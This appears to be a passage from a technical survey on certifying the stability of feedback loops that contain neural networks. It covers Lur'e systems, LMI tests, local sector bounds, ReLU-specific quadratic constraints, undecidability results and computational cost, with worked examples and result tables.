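Time re-enters the problem when a feedforward network controls a machine. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, consider a linear system x(i+1) = Ax(i) + Bu(i) in which a network computes the control signal u from the state x. They collect the inputs of all the neurons, from every layer, in one vector y and the outputs in another vector v. Measured from the equilibrium, the loop becomes

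x(i+1) = Ax(i) + BW_out v(i), y(i) = Cx(i) + Ev(i), v(i) = g(y(i)).

W_out contains the weights of the output layer, C those of the first layer, and E those between the hidden layers. This is a Lur'e system with one nonlinearity per neuron, plus the extra term Ev that Nikolakopoulou and colleagues used for multilayer recurrent networks. Because the system again has a state, the analysis again uses the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, and the unknowns in the LMI are P and the weights on the neurons' quadratic constraints.

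Engineers often need a controller for a machine that is unstable without one. A global sector bound is useless in these cases because the sector [0, 1] contains the function g = 0, which switches the controller off, so no stability test that covers the whole sector can succeed.

Yin and colleagues therefore use local sectors. If a neuron's input stays between −r and r, tanh lies in the narrower sector [tanh(r)/r, 1], which excludes zero. A controller with a single neuron is enough to see the effect. Let the machine be x' = x + u, which runs away without control, and let u = −2tanh(x). Writing tanh(x) as hx gives

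x' = −(2h − 1)x,

so the state shrinks whenever h > ½. For |x| ≤ r, this is certain if tanh(r)/r > ½, which holds for every r below about 1.915. The certified region cannot be larger, because the loop has two further equilibria at ±1.915, where 2tanh(x) = x.

For a deeper network, Yin and his co-authors choose a range for the inputs of the first layer, compute from it the ranges in all later layers, and derive a local sector for each neuron. One LMI makes V fall at every step. A second set of inequalities keeps the region V ≤ 1 inside the chosen range, so a trajectory that starts in this region never leaves it, and the sectors remain valid. The region is an ellipsoid, and the loop is certain to settle from any starting state in it. A wider range allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so they suggest trying several ranges and keeping the best.

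They tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which falls over without control. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, had two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They also used local bounds for two other nonlinearities, the sine in the pendulum's equation and the motor's torque limit. They limited the inputs of the first layer to ±0.1, where tanh lies in the sector [0.997, 1] and is therefore almost linear. The certificate is valid for angles up to 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees, but covers only the starting states inside the ellipse.

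When the system being verified has dynamics, constraints can again compare a neuron's values at different times. Yin and colleagues add the simplest of the O'Shea–Zames–Falb constraints, which relates a neuron's values at two consecutive steps. It requires a filter that stores values from the previous step, which adds one state per neuron to the LMI.

The Lur'e–Postnikov integrals can also be added back to the Lyapunov function. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, study loops in which a recurrent network estimates a quantity that the controller cannot measure directly. Their Lyapunov function contains two integrals per neuron, one of φ(s) and one of ξs − φ(s), where ξ is the upper limit of the sector. In discrete time, the change in such an integral depends on the curve of φ between two successive values of y, and the slope bound limits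 this change.

Hilgert and Schwung found that two popular recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, do not fit this framework. Both use gates, which multiply a neuron's output by another signal to control how much of it is kept. A Lur'e system allows only linear operations between its nonlinearities, so it cannot include this product. They designed a gated network that avoids this problem and predicted about as accurately as the standard ones on a NASA benchmark. They also certified a control loop for a linearised boiler model.

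Aizerman's conjecture is true in one special case. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural controller as a single nonlinearity in a sector [γ₁, γ₂], within a loop whose state variables can never become negative. For nonnegative signals, a larger gain can only make the state larger, so the linear loop with gain γ₂ is the worst case. If that loop is stable, the neural loop decays exponentially from every nonnegative starting state, as long as the sector bound holds along the trajectory. The theorem also allows delays of any length and system parameters known only to within an interval.

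The LMI of Yin and colleagues grows with the total number of neurons, so it becomes large for controllers with many layers. Small-gain tests avoid this by reducing the whole network to its Lipschitz constant, but they ignore how the network and the machine interact. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by splitting up the full LMI and shrinking it with fast Lipschitz estimates. The size of the remaining control LMIs then depends only on the widths of the last two layers. The small-gain test is a special case of the paper's condition.

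Their condition compares two trajectories instead of measuring one trajectory's distance from an equilibrium, since biases in the network can move the equilibrium or remove it. The weights are diagonal for the reason Pauli and her co-authors identified. Wang and his co-authors also show by a counterexample that trajectories can approach one another without converging to any fixed point, so guaranteeing that they converge to one requires also assuming that at least one of them does.

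## Limitations inherited from absolute stability theory

The engineers who first studied the Lur'e problem did not know an actuator's exact response, so their certificates had to cover every curve in a sector. The designer of a neural network chooses the activation function and knows it exactly, but the certificates still cover the whole class. Two other limitations also date from the original theory. A global sector bound must hold for signals of every size, and a system that fails the test may still be stable. The amount of computation needed to solve the LMI became a problem only later, when engineers applied the method to networks with thousands of neurons.

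### Certificates that cover too many functions

The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals x for every x, because at least one of the two terms is always zero. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. The slope constraints cannot prove any bound below 2, because they also allow the activation g(y) = y, which turns the network into 2x.

For two inputs that differ by Δx, let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of the chords on the two neurons' graphs. The output changes by (s₁ + s₂)Δx. With ReLU, s₁ + s₂ is always 1, but the constraints require only that each slope lie between 0 and 1. In the network for |x|, the output changes by (s₁ − s₂)Δx. The magnitude of this change is never larger than |Δx|, even if the slopes are independent, so the certificate for |x| was exact.

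The Lipschitz LMI also ignores the biases, because they cancel when we subtract one input from another. Biases of 1 give the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals 2x for x between −1 and 1. This network has the same LMI as the one without biases, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives every quadratic constraint that ReLU imposes on such differences, and uses them to improve the Lipschitz bound of a simple network. Even this complete set cannot give a bound below 2 here, because the bound must also hold for the network with biases.

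Constraints on the signals themselves do solve the problem. Let v₁ = ReLU(x) and v₂ = ReLU(−x). The output of ReLU is never negative and never below its input, so v₁v₂ ≥ 0 and (v₁ − x)(v₂ + x) ≥ 0. It also equals either zero or the input, so v₁(v₁ − x) = 0 and v₂(v₂ + x) = 0. Now

(v₁ − v₂ − x)² + v₁v₂ + (v₁ − x)(v₂ + x) = v₁(v₁ − x) + v₂(v₂ + x) = 0.

No term on the left can be negative, so all three are zero and v₁ − v₂ = x. This proves that f(x) = x, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The proof needs products of one neuron's signals with the other's, which the sector inequalities do not contain.

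### Stability tests made for ReLU

Richardson, Turner and Gunn used products of signals from different neurons in 2023 to strengthen the circle and Popov criteria for ReLU. *Analysis of Lurie Systems for Learning and Control* (Richardson, 2026) gives the derivation. The classical sector constraint is vᵀT(y − v) ≥ 0, where T is diagonal with nonnegative entries. For ReLU, the diagonal entries of T can have either sign, as in DeepSDP, and the off-diagonal entries can be zero or negative because vᵢ(yⱼ − vⱼ) is never positive. One can also add vᵀQv ≥ 0 for any matrix Q with nonnegative entries.

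Two neurons that inhibit each other show how much this can gain:

x₁' = −x₁ − a·ReLU(x₂), x₂' = −x₂ − a·ReLU(x₁), with a > 0.

If we replace ReLU by g(y) = y, the difference x₁ − x₂ grows at the rate a − 1. No test for the whole slope class can therefore certify the network for a ≥ 1. With ReLU it settles for every a. To prove this, write v for the two outputs and r = v − x, so that vᵢrᵢ = 0. Take V = |x|² + λ|v|² with λ ≥ 0, which is a Lur'e–Postnikov function because the integral of ReLU is v²/2. Then

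V' = −2|r|² − 2(1 + λ)|v|² + 2a(r₁v₂ + r₂v₁) − 4a(1 + λ)v₁v₂.

The last term is never positive, and the others add up to a negative number whenever a² < 4(1 + λ). For any a, we can choose λ large enough to satisfy this condition, which completes the proof. With λ = 0, V is purely quadratic and the argument works only for a < 2.

This certificate covers only zero input, whereas a slope certificate covers every constant input. A constant input can move the equilibrium, and ReLU measured from the new equilibrium is generally no longer ReLU. If a = 2 and both neurons receive the input 1, the network has three equilibria, (1/3, 1/3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), rather than one.

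The new tests also have more unknowns. For m neurons, T and Q each have m² entries, while a diagonal T has only m. In the strengthened Popov criterion, some unknowns multiply each other, so the condition becomes an LMI only after the user fixes some of them. Richardson reports that the gain over the classical tests is largest for high-dimensional systems.

ReLU constraints can also compare values at different times. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, derive constraints for a single ReLU that include the O'Shea–Zames–Falb constraints as a special case. One of their examples is the loop

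y(i+1) = 0.5y(i) − α(2φ(y(i)) + 0.92φ(y(i−1))).

The table gives the largest α that each kind of constraint could certify. "Dynamic" constraints use a filter that stores the N previous values. "Static" constraints come from the group's earlier paper, *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), and treat N time steps as one step of a larger loop with N copies of φ.

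| Constraints | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |
| ReLU, static | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| Slopes in [0, 1], dynamic | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Slopes in [0, 1], static | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |

With φ(y) = y the loop becomes unstable at α = 1/0.92, or about 1.087, so no certificate for the slope class can go beyond that value. With ReLU the loop is stable for every α. If α is at least 1/4, a positive y makes the next two values zero or negative, after which φ stays at zero and y halves at every step. The slope constraints already cover smaller values of α. The increase in the certified limit from 0.911 to 221.2 is therefore real, but the loop is also stable above 221.2, where the better test cannot certify it. The method so far handles only one ReLU, and extending it to many neurons is future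 work.

In their 2024 paper, Vahedi Noori and colleagues also describe the complete set of static quadratic constraints for ReLU. Once the signs of the inputs are fixed, the outputs of ReLU are linear in the magnitudes of the inputs. A quadratic constraint is therefore valid exactly when, for each pattern of signs, the resulting quadratic form is nonnegative for all nonnegative magnitudes, which is the copositivity condition from Kharitenko's test. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons, and checking the condition exactly is hard even for one pattern. The complete set is therefore most useful as a source of smaller families of constraints that a solver can handle.

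The only two functions that satisfy the complete set of quadratic constraints are ReLU applied to every neuron and its mirror image, min(0, y), applied to every neuron. No set of purely quadratic constraints can distinguish them, because a quadratic form does not change when all signals change sign. DeepSDP excludes the mirror image with the linear constraint v ≥ 0.

### Sector bounds when signals stay small

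For |y| ≤ 1, tanh lies in the local sector [0.762, 1]. A test that uses the global sector [0, 1] can fail even on a loop that is globally stable, such as

x(i+1) = x(i) − ½tanh(x(i)).

Each step moves x towards zero without passing it, so the loop settles from every starting state. But the sector [0, 1] includes the function g = 0, for which x never moves, so no certificate exists for the whole sector. If |x| ≤ 1, the narrower sector applies, and each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.5 and 0.62. The same argument works on any bounded range of x, but the upper bound on the factor is closer to 1 for a wider range.

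Many industrial controllers have the same difficulty because they contain an integrator, which sums the error over time to remove a constant offset. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2025) shows that its global LMI has a solution only if the loop is stable, with the same quadratic Lyapunov function, both for g(y) = y and for g = 0. With g = 0 nothing corrects the integrator, so the LMI has no solution for such a loop.

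Steil and Ritter had expected that using properties such as the boundedness of the activation would give better tests. La Bella and his co-authors use boundedness in one of two LMIs that certify stability in a region around the equilibrium. This LMI compares the activation with the saturation function, for which control theorists had a good regional inequality. The difference sat(y) − tanh(y) lies in the sector [0, 0.2384], where 0.2384 is 1 − tanh(1), and a second constraint accounts for this difference. The solver finds the shape of the region and the Lyapunov function together.

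The other LMI narrows the sector to [h/(1 + h), 1], where h > 0. For tanh, h = 3.2 gives a sector of about [0.762, 1]. A larger h gives a narrower sector that is valid over a smaller range. The user solves the LMI for several values of h and keeps the largest region. If the linearised loop is stable, some h works, although the region may be very small.

Like the test of Yin and colleagues, both LMIs certify an ellipsoid of starting states. La Bella and colleagues tested the method on a simulated acid-neutralisation process. They fitted a tanh network to 30,000 measurements and designed a controller with an integrator. The global LMI had no solution, while both regional LMIs produced a controller for a network with three states. The saturation-based LMI certified a larger ellipsoid but had numerical problems with more than three states. The LMI based on sector narrowing had a solution for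 every size they tried, up to 50 states.

A regional certificate gives no guarantee if a disturbance pushes the state out of the ellipsoid. In the acid example, requiring the controller to suppress disturbances more strongly made the certified ellipsoid smaller. Some loops, however, can only have a regional certificate because they are not globally stable. The fourth-order tanh loop, for example, has a stable equilibrium but also a hidden oscillation.

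Regional analysis offers no such advantage for a ReLU loop without biases. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) proves that such a loop is globally asymptotically stable if and only if it is locally asymptotically stable. This holds because ReLU(βy) = β·ReLU(y) for every β ≥ 0, so multiplying a trajectory by β gives another trajectory. If a trajectory that starts far from the origin does not converge to it, neither do scaled copies that start arbitrarily close to the origin. With biases, restricting the range can help again. In the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), the second neuron is inactive for x ≥ 1, so the Lipschitz constant there is 1, compared with 2 over all x.

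### What a failed test leaves open

When the LMI for a network with many neurons has no solution, the S-procedure may be the cause. Methods for large networks can also fail to find a solution that exists. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues adjusts one group of unknowns at a time and returns "unknown" if it finds no certificate within a set number of rounds, even though the full LMI may have a solution.

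No algorithm can remove this uncertainty in general. In 2001 Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for networks of the form

x(i+1) = sat(Wx(i)),

where sat cuts off each entry at −1 and 1. This means that no algorithm can take an arbitrary matrix W with rational entries and always determine in finite time whether the network is stable. Any test that always finishes and never certifies an unstable network must therefore reject some stable ones. The same is true for recurrent ReLU networks with biases, because sat(y) = ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(y − 1) − 1.

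The theorem does not make the stability of any particular network undecidable. If ‖W‖ < 1, for example, a short calculation proves that the network above is stable. Nor does the theorem make the gap left by a particular LMI unavoidable, since a better test may always close part of it. The theorem also concerns a single known activation function. Deciding whether a network is stable for every function in a class is a different problem, and sometimes an easier one. For symmetric Hopfield networks, the eigenvalues of W completely determine the answer.

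The theorem does not apply to feedforward networks either. A ReLU network has finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons, and it is linear within each pattern. An exact algorithm can therefore check a bounded set of inputs described by linear inequalities, although this can take exponential time.

When a test fails, it is best to look for a counterexample as well as a proof. The true stability limit lies between the certified limit and a known instability. In the loop Kharitenko used to disprove Carrasco's conjecture, the two are so close that almost no uncertainty remains. In many other cases the gap is wide, and a failed LMI should then be treated as inconclusive, not as evidence of instability.

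Aizerman's conjecture is true for loops whose signals stay nonnegative, and for these loops failing the linear test does prove instability. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, write such a loop as x' = Ax + BΦ(Cx), where Φ(z) lies between Σ₁z and Σ₂z for every z ≥ 0. These bounds allow the linear function Φ(z) = Σ₂z, and with it the loop does not settle if A + BΣ₂C is not stable.

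Their paper adds a formula for how much error in A the loop can tolerate. If the true matrix is A + DΔE, with known nonnegative matrices D and E, stability is certain as long as

‖Δ‖ < 1/‖E(A + BΣ₂C)⁻¹D‖.

For x' = −3x + φ(x) with φ in the sector [0, 2], the formula gives 1. In the worst case, φ(x) = 2x, the equation becomes x' = −x, so the coefficient −3 can rise by any amount less than 1 without losing stability. Once the neural network's sector is known, the calculation needs only one matrix inverse, and the size of that matrix does not depend on the number of neurons. But the restriction to nonnegative signals excludes most control loops, including any whose state must take values on both sides of its target.

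### The cost of the LMI

The LMI for the circle criterion has n(n + 1)/2 + m unknowns for n state variables and m nonlinearities. A classical loop with three state variables and one nonlinearity has seven unknowns, six in P and one weight. A Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 state variables and 1,000 nonlinearities, which gives about 500,000 unknowns. By Richardson's formula for one version of the O'Shea–Zames–Falb test for several identical nonlinearities, the same network would need about 3.5 million. He notes that the size of the matrices slows the solver even more than the number of unknowns, and that this version involves larger matrices and twelve matrix inequalities instead of three.

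Engineers in the 1960s had no reason to worry about this growth, because their loops contained few nonlinearities. Wang and colleagues measured the current limits for feedforward networks inside control loops, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. They computed upper bounds on how strongly a disturbance can affect a loop whose network has 50 neurons per layer. The full LMI worked for 60 layers, or 3,000 neurons, but ran out of memory at 80 layers. A method that splits the LMI into smaller overlapping pieces also failed at 80 layers.

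The reduced method avoids the large matrix by summarising the earlier layers with a fast Lipschitz estimate. The results for the two test systems show how much accuracy this loses. Smaller bounds on the disturbance effect are better, and each entry for the reduced and small-gain methods uses the best Lipschitz estimate obtained at that depth.

| Method | One state, 60 layers | One state, 5,000 layers | Five states, 60 layers | Five states, 5,000 layers |
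|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LMI | 6.41 | out of memory | 7.68 | out of memory |
| Reduced method | 6.46 | 6.92 | 7.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain | 7.14 | 7.61 | 9.20 | 10.29 |

At 60 layers, the reduced method comes within one percent of the full LMI. At 5,000 layers, the most accurate Lipschitz estimate ran out of memory, and another that solves a small LMI for each layer did not finish within an hour. That left only formulas that need less computation but generally give looser bounds. With 50 neurons per layer, a network of this depth has 250,000 neurons, so depth alone is no longer the main obstacle, but width still is because the remaining LMIs grow with the number of neurons in the last two layers.

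The loss of accuracy can be larger in a more realistic loop. Wang and colleagues also studied spacecraft docking, with a tanh network of two hidden layers of 256 neurons correcting a conventional controller. The full LMI still fits in memory and gives a bound of 1.15. The reduced method gives 1.23 with its best Lipschitz estimate and 1.48 with its worst, while the small-gain bounds range from 1.79 to 2.10.
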